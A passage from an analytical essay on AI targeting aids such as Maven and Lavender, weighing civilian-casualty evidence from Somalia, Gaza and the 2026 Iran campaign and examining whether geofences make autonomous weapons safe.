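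A slower campaign might also have reached Minab later. Iran closed its schools that morning, so a strike the next day would probably have hit an empty building. But Trump had made Iran's navy a priority, and planners might well have put its bases first even on a much shorter target list. It also isn't clear how much of the first day's pace was due to AI.

AI might have prevented the strike. Albergotti notes that a simple internet search could have found the school, which appeared in Iranian business listings. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, relaying Bloomberg, reports that Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes after the strike. Maven now has some of the functions that were needed. It can reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies, and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian.

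Those changes suggest that the earlier version did too little of this. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features that protect civilians in AI tools, and so don't get them. The new Maven still can't correct the official database by itself, so an analyst has to act on each flag. Commanders reportedly had warnings before the Minab strike too.

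### Would more time have helped?

More time at the approval screen would probably have changed nothing, because the entry was wrong. Even if the law had required a minimum of five seconds, or five minutes, the person approving the strike would not have seen the analyst's note from 2019.

Time to obtain new evidence could have helped, because the check reportedly requested in the warnings could have exposed the error. Suppose an analyst needs one hour to recheck a target using a recent satellite image and a search of public maps. Rechecking 1,000 targets would then take 125 analysts one eight-hour day. The New York Times reports that the DIA and the agency that handles satellite imagery have dozens, even hundreds, of analysts at the military's regional and other major commands.

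The hour per target is an assumption, and some sites would take much longer. But the US and Israel chose when to start the war, so planners could have spread the work over the preceding weeks. Haste is therefore a weaker excuse for them than for the Patriot crew that had a minute to judge an approaching aircraft.

Extra time wouldn't have been enough unless someone had also been assigned to use it. The school had public entrances for about a decade, and the analyst's note existed for almost seven years. During that time, several reviews failed to correct the database.

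### Would an autonomous weapon have spared the school?

*Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports a Ukrainian drone developer's view that Minab exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. The New York Times identified the missile in the strike as a Tomahawk, a cruise missile that steers itself to a target people have selected. An autonomous weapon that just flew to the same coordinates and exploded would have killed the same children.

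A weapon that had to find its own target inside the compound might have spared the school if its target profile had covered only patrol boats and missile launchers, because the building wouldn't have matched. It could still have mistaken a parent's lorry for a launcher. If the profile had instead covered every building that the database assigned to the base, the school would have matched.

A camera might have helped if the weapon's software had been trained to hold fire when it detected a play area or a crowd of parents at the gate. But children inside a classroom cannot be seen from above, and software trained without images of painted sports fields might not have recognized one.

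Autonomous software could also have enforced a rule that the commanders reportedly bypassed. Engineers could program a weapon to reject any target whose intelligence was more than a year old, even on the morning a war began. Its users could still switch the rule off or enter a new date without rechecking the target. A targeting aid could apply the same rule by blocking approval until an analyst had attached a recent image and recorded the building's current use.

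## Have targeting aids reduced civilian casualties?

Supporters of targeting aids say more precise software saves civilian lives. An excerpt from Manson's book in Breaking Defense (2026) describes AI's "cheerleaders" as believing that algorithms will limit civilian and friendly-fire casualties. A Palantir spokesperson called Maven's technology critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war", according to Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026). In November 2023, the Israeli military said its AI-supported attacks did minimal harm to non-combatants.

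The strongest argument that targeting aids reduce civilian casualties comes from research on how civilians die in war. In *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, Lewis and Ilachinski (2022) draw on about 2,000 incidents analysed by CNA, a research organisation that advises the US military. In most of the cases they reviewed, the attackers did not expect to harm civilians when they decided to attack. In about half of the incidents, forces had mistaken civilians for the target, although US forces in Afghanistan had assumed that civilians usually died because they were close to a real target. If most of these deaths happen because attackers miss something, software that detects more should prevent some of them.

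In the Lieber Institute's *Artificial Intelligence for Better Protection of Civilians During Urban Warfare* (2024), Anna Greipl, a researcher at the Geneva Academy, proposes also using AI to simulate cities for training, map hospitals and power plants, and, after an attack, study which precautions worked.

These researchers describe what AI could do. Greipl regrets that governments have preferred to invest in faster and more precise targeting, and Lewis and Ilachinski saw no military trying to field tools for the purpose of protecting civilians. So the researchers could be right about what AI could do even if the aids now in use have not saved any civilians.

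### How could an aid spare civilians?

Better identification would address the most basic error. If a drone crew loses sight of a fighter's car behind a building and picks up a similar car on the other side, software could compare the two and warn the crew that they may now be following a civilian's car. It could also look for a red cross or red crescent on a roof. Crews often miss these symbols because, as CNA's *Emerging Technologies and Civilian Harm Mitigation* (2023) explains, many battlefield sensors work in infrared, which makes coloured symbols harder to see. Lewis and Ilachinski report that Australian forces have found symbol recognition useful in field experiments.

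A second program could watch the wider area around a target and warn the crew of anyone approaching while there was still time to abort or steer the weapon away. Drone operators often zoom in just before an attack and fail to notice someone walking into the area. Lewis and Ilachinski list this among the leading causes of civilian harm in recent US operations.

Software could also improve damage estimates, which staff may prepare days or weeks before a strike. It could compare the image they used with a newer one and show, for instance, that there are now three more cars outside a house. The statistical models behind the estimates also need improvement. Lewis and Ilachinski found that militaries did not use the results of real strikes to correct them.

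An aid that locates a target more precisely may let planners choose a smaller munition. The distance at which a blast reaches a given pressure grows roughly with the cube root of the explosive's weight. A charge one-eighth the weight therefore produces that pressure out to about half the distance and over about a quarter of the area, although flying fragments can still kill people farther away. Using a smaller bomb protects bystanders more than it protects a civilian mistaken for a fighter, because the attackers are aiming at that person.

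The last possible benefit is time. Lewis and Ilachinski describe a helicopter crew who saw two people digging in a road that military vehicles often used. The crew suspected that they were planting a bomb but didn't have to attack immediately, so they moved the helicopter to another angle and saw that the two people were children. If software cuts an hour's search to a minute, an analyst can use the other 59 minutes for this kind of second look, or an army can use them to find more targets.

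Lewis and Ilachinski applied their ideas to the 2021 Kabul strike that killed ten civilians and concluded that several tools might have averted it. But they already knew what had gone wrong, and a real operator would also have to deal with the tools' false alarms. Software also can't reliably recover details that a camera never recorded, and according to Marguiles (2025), in *Benchmarks for Reducing Civilian Harm in Armed Conflict*, the US Air Force's inspector general found that a lack of high-resolution video had contributed to the error.

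### Somalia before and after Maven

The most direct attempt to test the claim with casualty data is a joint investigation by The Intercept and Airwars. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) compares US strikes in Somalia in the two years before and the two years after Maven's computer vision arrived there in December 2017. The strikes come from Airwars's records, which include attacks that local sources attribute to US forces but the US has not acknowledged. Bot Mutiny summarises the main figures, and the last row is calculated from them by division.

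| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum number of civilians killed | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes reported to have killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Civilian deaths rose mostly because there were more strikes. At the previous rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, 35 more than in the earlier period. The other 19 added deaths came from the higher rate per strike.

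The rise in the rate could easily be due to chance. It went from about nine of 64 strikes (one in seven) to about 31 of 153 (one in five). If the true rate had stayed the same, a gap at least that large would appear roughly a quarter of the time. Deaths per strike vary even more, because one attack on a crowded place can kill dozens of people.

Other things changed too. President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities" in March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived. Until then, forces could strike only with near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and private contractors took on a larger role. Since the "before" period includes several months under the looser rules, the comparison doesn't cleanly measure the effect of either Maven or those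 rules.

Shabibi acknowledges that other factors contributed. The number of strikes that Maven assisted is classified (Shabibi, 2026, *Maven's dawn*, Airwars version), and some of the 153 strikes may have had no help from it.

The investigation does not support the claim that Maven made strikes in Somalia safer, and it is only weak evidence that Maven made them more dangerous. It also concerns an early, error-prone product. According to Bot Mutiny, Manson's book reports that the first models' accuracy was below 30 percent in unfamiliar terrain and at times below 10 percent, though their first training footage came from Somalia. Engineers built those models to find targets, whereas Greipl and Lewis mainly propose tools that warn of civilians.

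Shabibi describes a US attack in Syria, aided by Maven, that may have killed civilians. In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the village of Barisha. Maven detected a vehicle nearby that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Barakat, a survivor, told the US broadcaster NPR that he and two friends were going home from work at an olive press. His friends died and he lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim that they were civilians harmed by mistake, and never released the results of a second review.

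If Barakat's account is right, better detection led to the deaths, because the vehicle would probably have driven on if nobody had noticed it. The software correctly detected a vehicle but did not show the commander who was in it. An aid that detects more objects without helping to identify them can expose more civilians to attack.

### Harm per strike and total harm

A targeting aid can make each strike safer for civilians and still increase the total number killed. Suppose a force carries out 100 strikes that kill an average of 0.5 civilians each, or 50 in total. If it then adopts an aid that halves the average to 0.25 but lets it carry out 400 strikes, the total rises to 100.

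If *S* is the number of strikes and *h* the average number of civilian deaths per strike, total deaths are

*D* = *S* × *h*.

If the number of strikes grows by a factor of *k*, total civilian deaths fall only if civilian deaths per strike, *h*, drop below 1/*k* of their old value. A force that strikes four times as often must therefore cut civilian deaths per strike by more than 75 percent to kill fewer civilians overall.

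Someone defending the aid could reply that this compares the wrong things. If the force would have struck all 400 targets anyway, over a longer period, it would have killed 200 civilians without the aid and 100 with it. Extra air strikes might also replace an artillery barrage that would have killed more people, or shorten the war. But if 300 of the targets would never have been listed without the aid, using it caused the additional deaths.

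The answer depends on whether an aid mainly finds the same targets sooner or finds targets the force would not otherwise have attacked. In *Algorithms of war*, Stewart and Hinds (2023), advisers at the International Committee of the Red Cross, consider the promise of less civilian harm together with that of a faster tempo. They are right to do so, because a faster tempo can cancel out a gain in safety.

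### How many civilian deaths did Israel allow per target?

The war in Gaza is the clearest example of a military wanting more targets than its staff could supply. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, relays an Israeli newspaper's account of a cabinet meeting about two days into the war. The chief of staff reported strikes on 1,500 targets, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why there hadn't been 5,000. When told the army didn't have that many approved targets, Netanyahu replied, "I don't care about targets." By 10 November 2023, the army said it had attacked 15,000 targets.

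Ben Daniel argues that Israel could not have killed on this scale without AI. That is hard to prove, since an air force can destroy a city without a target list, and Netanyahu was reportedly willing to bomb without one. But the army's procedures required approved targets, and software helped supply them much faster.

Army commanders, rather than software, decided how many civilian deaths to accept. +972's April 2024 investigation reported that in the first weeks of the war, the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior fighter Lavender marked, and more than 100 for some senior commanders. The New York Times later reported that an order on the first day of the war let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilians per strike. In earlier wars in Gaza, the limit had rarely reached ten.

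The number of civilian deaths commanders allow determines whether an accurate damage estimate saves anyone. Suppose software correctly counts five relatives at home with each of 100 junior fighters. If commanders allow no civilian deaths, they call off the strikes, and all 500 relatives survive. If they allow up to 15 deaths per fighter, they can approve every strike, and all 500 may die.

The 2026 documentary *NAZA* is named after the Israeli army's abbreviation for the civilians it expects to die in a strike. According to Anadolu Agency's *İsrail'in Gazze'de sivilleri toplu halde bombalayan gizli bir sistem kullandığı belirtildi*, Israeli military personnel say in the film that they used a secret system to bomb Palestinians who were with their families at night. Software that alerts commanders when a target has come home makes him easier to find, but at the time when his family is most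 likely to be there.

The promise of smaller munitions was also poorly kept. +972's sources said the army preferred to use unguided bombs against junior fighters because it didn't want to use expensive guided weapons on them.

The Israeli military denies that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes. It says officers judge each target individually and don't attack when the harm would be excessive. It acknowledged to The New York Times that it had changed its rules after Hamas's attack of 7 October 2023, but said it continued to follow the law. It also blames Hamas for fighting from among civilians. Such fighting would help explain a high toll, but it wouldn't show that targeting aids had lowered it.

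### Comparing the wars in Gaza

Israel fought in Gaza both before and after it had targeting aids, which allows a rough comparison. The target counts for the first three wars come from +972's November 2023 investigation *A mass assassination factory*. The death tolls are rounded figures from the UN and Gaza's health ministry, and include fighters.

| War | Main AI aids reported | Targets struck | Palestinians killed | Killed per target |
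|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | None | About 1,500 | About 170 | 0.11 |
| 2014 | None | 5,266–6,231 | About 2,250 | 0.36–0.43 |
| 2021 | The Gospel | About 1,500 | About 260 | 0.17 |
| 2023, to 10 November | The Gospel, Lavender | 15,000 | About 11,000 | 0.73 |

Deaths per target were less than half as high in 2021 as in 2014, and nearly twice as high in 2023 as in 2014, but neither comparison fairly shows the effect of AI. Israel invaded on the ground in 2014 and 2023 but not in 2012 or 2021, so the two deadlier wars include deaths from tanks, artillery and street fighting. A "target" can also be anything from a rocket launcher in a field to a block of flats.

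Civilian casualties seem to depend more on the rules commanders set and the kind of war they fight than on whether they have a targeting aid. The Israeli military had the Gospel in both 2021 and 2023, and deaths per target were more than four times as high in the later war.

### What share of Gaza's dead were civilians?

According to Ben Daniel, Gaza's health ministry had recorded more than 72,000 deaths by February 2026, and Israeli military officials had reportedly accepted a figure of around 70,000 in January. The ministry doesn't separate fighters from civilians, so estimates of the civilian share depend on whose count of fighters they use.

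In January 2025, the Israeli military said it had killed nearly 20,000 fighters. Gaza's health ministry had by then counted about 47,000 deaths, which implies that at least 57 percent of the dead were civilians. In August 2025, The Guardian, +972 and the Hebrew news site Local Call reported on a classified Israeli intelligence database that listed 8,900 named fighters as dead or probably dead as of May 2025. The ministry had counted 53,000 deaths by that point, which implies a civilian share of 83 percent. The military said the published figures were incorrect.

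The 83 percent is probably somewhat too high, because the database could not include fighters Israel had killed but not identified. The 57 percent may be too low if troops reported dead civilians as fighters. Ben Daniel also quotes the army's deputy chief of staff describing all of the roughly 70,000 dead as "terrorists", which cannot be right because they include thousands of young children.

Neither estimate isolates the software's effect, because both include people killed in ground fighting and in strikes that planners chose without an aid. But they do show that heavy use of targeting aids was not enough to keep civilian deaths low. In an essay hostile to the war, Ben Daniel argues that precision, if anything, encourages governments to use more force. He cites Israeli experience, in which bombs became more accurate while the number of unintended victims grew. This is only a correlation,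 but it is consistent with the rise in strikes, since more strikes can kill more civilians in total even when each one is more accurate.

### The 2026 campaign against Iran

The White House said that all of the more than 13,000 targets US forces struck in Iran in 38 days were legitimate military targets. Klare notes that journalists documented destroyed civilian facilities, and the Minab school is a clear exception. Even a lawful target can have civilians in or near it. The White House's list includes 1,450 targets in Iran's industrial base, and factories have civilian workers.

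By October, Airwars had named 157 victims at Minab. That is 0.012 deaths per target when divided by 13,000 targets, or 0.16 when divided by the roughly 1,000 targets of the first day. Both figures are lower limits on civilian deaths per target because they leave out everyone who died elsewhere.

The answer also depends on how an analyst measures harm. The Minab strike was one of about 1,000 that day, so it added only about 0.1 percentage points to the share of strikes that harmed civilians. An aid could lower that share by preventing many small errors and still raise the death toll through one large error.

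Earlier American wars offer a rough benchmark. Rainforest Journalism Fund cites an Airwars analysis, which found that more than 91,000 US air strikes in the 20 years after September 2001 killed up to 48,308 civilians, or as many as 0.53 per strike. At that upper rate, 13,000 strikes would kill about 6,900 civilians.

A much lower toll in Iran still wouldn't prove that Maven had saved lives. Many of the earlier strikes supported troops fighting in crowded cities such as Mosul and Raqqa, while the opening campaign against Iran was an air and missile attack on targets that included air defences and command posts. Total casualty counts for Iran also combine American and Israeli strikes, so dividing them by American targets alone would exaggerate the harm per American strike.

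The campaign has no obvious comparison group either. Hudson (2026) writes in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 US strikes. If so, too few similar strikes in the same war were made without Maven to allow a comparison.

There is also little sign that the fast pace saved lives by ending the war early. In July, Admiral Cooper reportedly told Washington that US forces had mostly exhausted their list of targets in Iran, but O'Connor describes the war as still going on in late November. A commander who runs out of important targets may stop, or may use the software to find less important ones. Strikes on less important targets have less military value to weigh against the risk to civilians.

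### What else could change the numbers?

Population density affects how many civilians are killed or injured. A bomb that misses a launcher in a city is more likely to hit civilians than one that misses in the desert, so a change in where a force fights can outweigh any improvement in its software.

The cuts to Central Command's civilian-harm team removed people who might have prevented civilian deaths and people who would have investigated them, so official figures could show fewer deaths even if more civilians died.

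Official counts were already far below outside ones. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* puts civilian deaths from declared or likely US actions at 91 to 167, while US forces have confirmed five. Airwars counts a death in that range only if US forces have confirmed it or at least two credible sources report it. Including every local allegation raises the range to 244 to 407. Some of those reports may be wrong, especially those from areas controlled by al-Shabaab, the armed group the US is fighting. But a researcher using only the five confirmed deaths would have almost nothing to compare from year to year.

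The number of strikes is also uncertain. The Intercept (2020) reported that Airwars had counted 204 US attacks in Somalia that the military acknowledged, or 280 including unconfirmed ones. For the same number of deaths, the average per attack is more than a third higher with the lower count.

Even the total number of deaths in Gaza is disputed. A household survey led by the economist Michael Spagat estimated about 75,000 violent deaths by early January 2025, when the health ministry had recorded about 46,000. Bodies under rubble are one likely reason for the gap.

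Undercounting can hide a fall in civilian deaths as well as a rise. If reporters gained better access to an area after a targeting aid was introduced, recorded deaths could rise even while actual deaths fell. A before-and-after comparison is reliable only if people search for deaths equally thoroughly in both periods.

### What data would settle the question?

A military can measure its own progress in reducing civilian harm, as international forces did in Afghanistan. They began tracking this harm in late 2008. CNA analysed the incidents, and commanders changed their rules for air strikes and checkpoints. Lewis and Ilachinski report that civilian harm fell by 20 percent within a year. Harm per operation also fell where analysts could measure it. In January 2011, analysts noticed that this rate was rising for several types of operation, and it fell again after headquarters made changes.

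CNA was judging measures that its own work had helped to produce, and its finding, too, rests on a before-and-after comparison. The finding is still better evidence than anything available for Maven or Lavender, and it concerns changes in rules and tactics, not AI.

To study an aid in the same way, a military would have to record whether the aid nominated, ranked or only displayed the target in each strike, and which warnings it gave. It would also have to record the location, the munition, the rules in force, the number of civilian deaths that staff expected, and the number that investigators later found, using reports from local people as well as video. Researchers would also need records of rejected targets, because a casualty count doesn't show the lives saved when a warning stops an attack on, for example, a wedding.

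The military would then need a fair comparison. Software usually reaches units gradually, so commanders could choose at random which units received a civilian-warning tool first. This would make differences between early and late units less likely to come from the terrain or the rules. If 20 percent of strikes harm civilians without the tool, detecting a fall to 10 percent would take about 200 strikes in each group, and detecting a fall to 15 percent would take about 900. The Somalia investigation covered 217 strikes in total. The Iran campaign had enough strikes, but almost all of them used Maven.

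It would be safer and cheaper to start by running the warning tools on recordings of past strikes. CNA's roughly 2,000 incidents could show how often a tool would have raised an alarm before civilians died, and recordings of strikes that harmed no civilians could show how often it would have raised a false alarm. These tests could not show whether a commander would have heeded the warning.

The US military doesn't seem to reliably keep even basic records of AI's role in its strikes. In February 2024, it struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. According to Airwars, Central Command's chief technology officer said that Maven's algorithms had helped identify them. The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’* (2026) names Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student, as the first civilian known to have died in strikes that officials acknowledged were AI-assisted. Central Command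 later said it "did not know" about AI's role. Lewis told O'Connor that a military that doesn't assess its AI-assisted operations can't say whether its tools are making things better or worse.

The US is publishing less about its strikes in Somalia as their number grows. DeCamp (2026) reports in *US Africa Command Says It Has Launched 68 Airstrikes in Somalia* that the US carried out a record 124 strikes there in 2025, after Trump again loosened the rules. Africa Command had acknowledged another 106 for 2026 by 3 December. In 2025, Africa Command stopped publishing casualty estimates and assessments of possible civilian harm, according to DeCamp (2026) in *US Announces Two More Airstrikes in Somalia*.

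## Does a geofence make autonomous fire safe?

A geofence is a software boundary outside which a weapon may not attack. If only enemy forces are inside it, an autonomous weapon can make many mistakes without hurting a civilian, so an army might accept software there that it would never trust in a city. Commanders can also limit the time and the type of target. For example, they might let a drone attack only tanks, only between 14:00 and 15:00, and only in a two-by-five-kilometre strip of farmland.

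Planners draw the strip on a map and load the coordinates of its corners into the drone. In flight, the drone works out its position from satellite signals and motion sensors. When its software detects a possible tank, it uses the drone's height and the camera's angle to estimate where the object is, and blocks the attack if that point lies outside the strip. Checking only the drone's own position wouldn't be enough, because a drone just inside the boundary can see and hit things beyond it.

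If the drone leaves the geofence or exceeds its time limit, a fail-safe takes over. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by SIPRI and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), suggests that the drone could stop, destroy itself or return to a set area. It also describes marking schools and hospitals as places the weapon may not attack, which in effect puts smaller geofences inside the main one.

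### Kill boxes and free-fire zones

Armed forces drew such areas long before they had drones. In US doctrine, a "kill box" is a block of airspace and the ground beneath it where pilots may attack ground targets without further clearance from the commander who set it up. In the 1991 Gulf War, coalition planners divided Kuwait and southern Iraq into boxes roughly 30 miles on a side. A kill box saves time on coordination, but pilots must still identify what they attack.

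In the "free-fire zones" of the Vietnam War, American and South Vietnamese forces told villagers to leave, and troops then tended to treat anyone who remained as the enemy. Many farmers stayed, or came back to tend their crops.

A geofence can limit where a weapon identifies targets, so that it looks for tanks but only inside the fenced strip. It can also replace identification, so that the weapon attacks every vehicle or person it detects there, because planners have decided that anyone in the strip must be an enemy. Both kinds of fence look the same on a map, and the same drone could operate under either.

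A geofence that replaces identification needs much simpler software, because detecting a person is easier than establishing that the person is a soldier. This kind of fence will therefore appeal most to an army whose software is poor.

### How many wrongful attacks should a commander expect?

Suppose that *C* civilians are in the fenced area, that the weapon has a chance *p* of detecting each of them during a mission, and that it has a chance *m* of misclassifying a civilian it has detected as a target. The expected number of wrongful attacks is

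*W* = *C* × *p* × *m*.

With 40 civilians, a 50 percent chance of detection and a 5 percent chance of misclassification, the result is one. If all but two of the civilians leave, it falls to 0.05, or one wrongful attack in every 20 missions. If the weapon attacks everyone it detects, *m* is 100 percent. These invented figures give four cases:

| | 40 civilians present | 2 civilians present |
|---|---|---|
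| Weapon identifies targets, with 5% error | 1 | 0.05 |
| Weapon attacks everyone it detects | 20 | 1 |

In this example, identification protects civilians exactly as well as evacuating 95 percent of them. If an army evacuates that many and then switches off identification, the expected number of wrongful attacks is still one per mission, the same as before the evacuation.

The result for two civilians is also less reassuring if the missions continue. Each civilian has a 2.5 percent chance of being attacked in each mission. If the errors are independent, the expected number of civilians attacked at least once over 30 missions is about 1.1, slightly more than in a single mission over 40 people.

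The commander also has to guess *C*. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that two civilians remain and a 10 percent chance that the evacuation failed and 40 remain. The expected number of wrongful attacks with identification is then 0.145, nearly three times the figure for a successful evacuation. More than two-thirds of that risk comes from the unlikely case in which the evacuation failed.

The formula counts only attacks aimed at civilians. It leaves out a farmer who dies because he was standing near a real tank.

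### At sea, in the air and in evacuated strips

A fence works best where few civilians go and where the military can tell who is there. At sea, merchant ships usually broadcast their identity and position, and navies can announce an exclusion zone in advance. Some military targets there are also distinctive. In a position paper on autonomous weapons, the ICRC (2026) gives the example of a weapon that responds to the sonar signature, shape and direction of a type of enemy submarine, which a merchant ship is unlikely to trigger.

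Existing autonomous weapons mostly operate away from civilians. The position paper adds that barriers sometimes keep civilians out, that many of the weapons are fixed in place, and that people supervise almost all of them in real time. Their record is therefore much better evidence for fences around a ship or a base than for a fence around a drone roaming over farmland with no radio link.

Civilian aircraft may still be within a weapon's range after a notice closes part of the airspace. In July 2014, Ukraine closed the airspace over its eastern war zone up to 32,000 feet. Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 was flying at 33,000 feet when a Buk anti-aircraft missile destroyed it, killing all 298 people on board. The closure kept airliners out of the lower airspace but did not limit how high the missile could fly. A geofence with a ceiling might have, if the crew had left it on. This is a reason to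 build the boundary into the weapon as well as publish it.

On land, the closest thing to a permanently evacuated strip is the Korean Demilitarized Zone, which is about four kilometres wide and lined with fences and minefields. But the South Korean village of Daeseong-dong lies inside it, and North Korean soldiers sometimes defect across it on foot, as one did in August 2024. A South Korean company developed the SGR-A1 sentry gun to guard the zone, though accounts differ on whether it can fire without approval. A gun that fired at everyone in the zone would kill defectors too.

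### What limits do the Red Cross and SIPRI recommend?

Boulanin and colleagues recommend combining three kinds of control. Users should limit the weapon's target types, area, running time and effects. They should control the surroundings, with exclusion zones at sea and in the air, and barriers, signs or spoken warnings on land. They should also supervise the weapon and be able to intervene. Users who control the surroundings must still make their own judgements about distinction, proportionality and precautions.

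In Boulanin and colleagues' analysis, how much a geofence can achieve depends on how well users can predict, observe and control what happens inside it, and on how far an enemy can interfere. A contested front line is a poor setting on all four counts. If jamming makes supervision impossible, Boulanin and colleagues would put more weight on limits such as narrow target types and fail-safes.

They distinguish more sharply between weapons that attack objects and weapons that attack people. Tight limits on the weapon and its surroundings might make live supervision unnecessary in some narrow circumstances when the target is an object. They expect such limits to be inadequate when the target is a person, because a person's legal protection can change from one moment to the next.

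Supervision can also require many people. Boulanin and colleagues cite a formula by the robotics researchers Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke, under which a team needs one person per vehicle, one per payload and one safety officer. Ten drones with one payload each would need 21 people. Few armies would assign that many people to ten drones, because they turn to autonomous drones partly to make up for a shortage of operators.

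The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes stricter rules on targets. It would ban autonomous weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", and would allow attacks on objects only if they are military objectives "by nature", such as tanks, warships, missiles and military radars. This would exclude a hotel or a civilian lorry, which can become a lawful target while soldiers are using it but may stop being one before the weapon arrives.

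Peter Maurer, a former president of the ICRC, described a weapon with a broader profile whose sensor mistakes a civilian bus for a troop transport of similar shape. The weapon begins striking every bus over a wide area, and its user can't stop it. A geofence would limit how many buses the weapon could reach. The ICRC's rule would try to prevent the first attack by restricting the weapon to vehicles that civilians don't drive.

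Those two rules would prohibit assuming that every person or vehicle inside the fence is hostile instead of identifying targets. They would also rule out autonomous attacks on many of the targets that armies in Ukraine most want to hit, since soldiers there often move on foot, on motorcycles or in ordinary cars. That is a real military disadvantage, but an army could still attack those targets with drones whose pilots choose what to hit.

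### Who stays in an evacuated area?

In March 2023, after seven months of fighting for Bakhmut, the Ukrainian government estimated that fewer than 4,000 civilians, including 38 children, remained in the city. About 70,000 people had lived there before the war, so around 94 percent had left. Even after this evacuation, which was successful by most standards, a geofence around Bakhmut would have enclosed thousands of civilians.

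Some people stay after an evacuation order because they are old or ill, are looking after someone who is, or have nowhere else to go. Others leave and return to feed animals or collect belongings. They are all still civilians under the law, even if they ignored the order.

Short-range drones have killed and injured civilians who remain near the front in Ukraine. The UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine recorded at least 395 civilian deaths and 2,635 injuries from these drones from February 2022 to April 2025. In January 2025, they caused 27 percent of civilian deaths and 30 percent of civilian injuries across the country, more than any other weapon.

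People steered most of these drones by live video, so the figures don't measure the error rate of autonomous weapons. But they show that *C* is well above zero in areas that soldiers regard as a battlefield. They also suggest that a person watching through a camera won't necessarily spare civilians. The head of the monitoring mission said the cameras should have made it easier to tell civilian objects from military ones.

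In Kherson, many of the attacks seem to have been deliberate. A UN commission of inquiry concluded in May 2025 that Russian drone operators had systematically attacked civilians along more than 100 kilometres of the Dnipro river, killing almost 150 people in less than a year. It found that the killings amounted to crimes against humanity. Russia denies targeting civilians. Telegram channels close to the Russian military had declared part of the area a "red zone" in which any moving vehicle was a legitimate target. This was in effect a geofence enforced by human pilots, who could attack a vehicle for moving inside the zone without identifying it as military.

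In December 2024, Israeli soldiers told the newspaper Haaretz that troops near the Netzarim corridor in Gaza shot anyone who crossed an unmarked line. An officer said the army had announced 200 people as dead militants but had confirmed only ten of them as known members of Hamas. The military replied that its operations there followed approved procedures. The other 190 weren't necessarily civilians, but the soldiers could infer very little about who they were from their crossing the line. A drone applying the same rule would have had no better information.

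### People whom an evacuation cannot remove

Even if every resident leaves, fighting brings other protected people into the area. Medics come when someone is wounded, and from above they may look just like the soldiers they are treating. The UN commission found that drones had struck ambulances in Kherson.

The wounded are also protected from attack. A soldier who is a lawful target at 14:10 may be unconscious at 14:11, after the first drone's attack. If a second drone attacks everyone it detects inside the fence, it will attack him too. Evacuating villagers before the mission doesn't prevent this, because the soldier becomes protected only when he is wounded during it.

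Surrender is even harder to recognise. The ICRC notes that there is no agreed way to surrender, and that states disagree even about whether a white flag means surrender or a wish to negotiate. A soldier putting down a rifle may look to a sensor like one about to raise it. The ICRC argues that attacking with large numbers of autonomous weapons that can't recognise surrender or injury may violate the ban on fighting so as to leave no survivors.

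Human soldiers also make this mistake. In December 2023, Israeli troops in Gaza shot dead three Israeli hostages who were shirtless and carrying a white cloth on a stick. But people have accepted surrenders by drone. Near Bakhmut in May 2023, a Russian soldier gestured to a Ukrainian drone for mercy. The pilot dropped him a note with instructions, and he followed the drone to Ukrainian lines. He could not have surrendered to a weapon programmed to attack any person inside a geofence.

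Friendly troops may also be inside the fence, since small groups from both sides can hold positions within a few hundred metres of each other. Radio beacons could identify friendly troops to a drone, but an enemy can detect the beacons, and jamming can block them. The drone also could not distinguish a soldier whose beacon had run out of power from anyone else.

### When the boundary is in the wrong place

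The front line can move after planners have drawn the fence. A soldier walking at four kilometres an hour can cross the two-kilometre strip in half an hour, so a friendly patrol that was outside the fence when the drone took off may be inside it when the drone starts to search.

Cars make the time limit harder to rely on. A family driving at 60 kilometres an hour can cover 15 kilometres in 15 minutes, so before launching even a 15-minute mission, the army would need to know about every car within 15 kilometres, or block the roads. In the ICRC's view, an attack begins when the weapon is activated, so users must first assess every strike it could carry out, anywhere in the area and at any time while it is active.

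Disrupted satellite positioning can shift the area where a drone is able to fire, even if nothing on the ground has changed. Jamming drowns out the satellite signal, so the drone has to estimate its position from its own motion sensors. A speed error of one metre per second in a constant direction would put that estimate off by 600 metres after ten minutes. Spoofing is more dangerous because it supplies a false signal. A spoofed drone could be over a village while its software places it above the empty strip, and it would still pass every boundary check.

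Designers can program the drone to check its satellite position against its motion sensors and pictures of the ground, and to hold fire when they do not match. Planners can also leave a safety margin inside the boundary. A 500-metre margin on every side would remove 60 percent of the two-by-five-kilometre strip, leaving an area of one by four kilometres. A commander under pressure may decide that the margin gives up too much of the area.

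The ICRC lists spoofing and hacking among the reasons autonomous weapons are less reliable in war than in peacetime, so a geofence that works perfectly on a test range may still fail in war. Testers would have to jam and spoof the drone as an enemy would, and check that it stops attacking when it can no longer determine its position.

### Is a fenced drone safer than a minefield?

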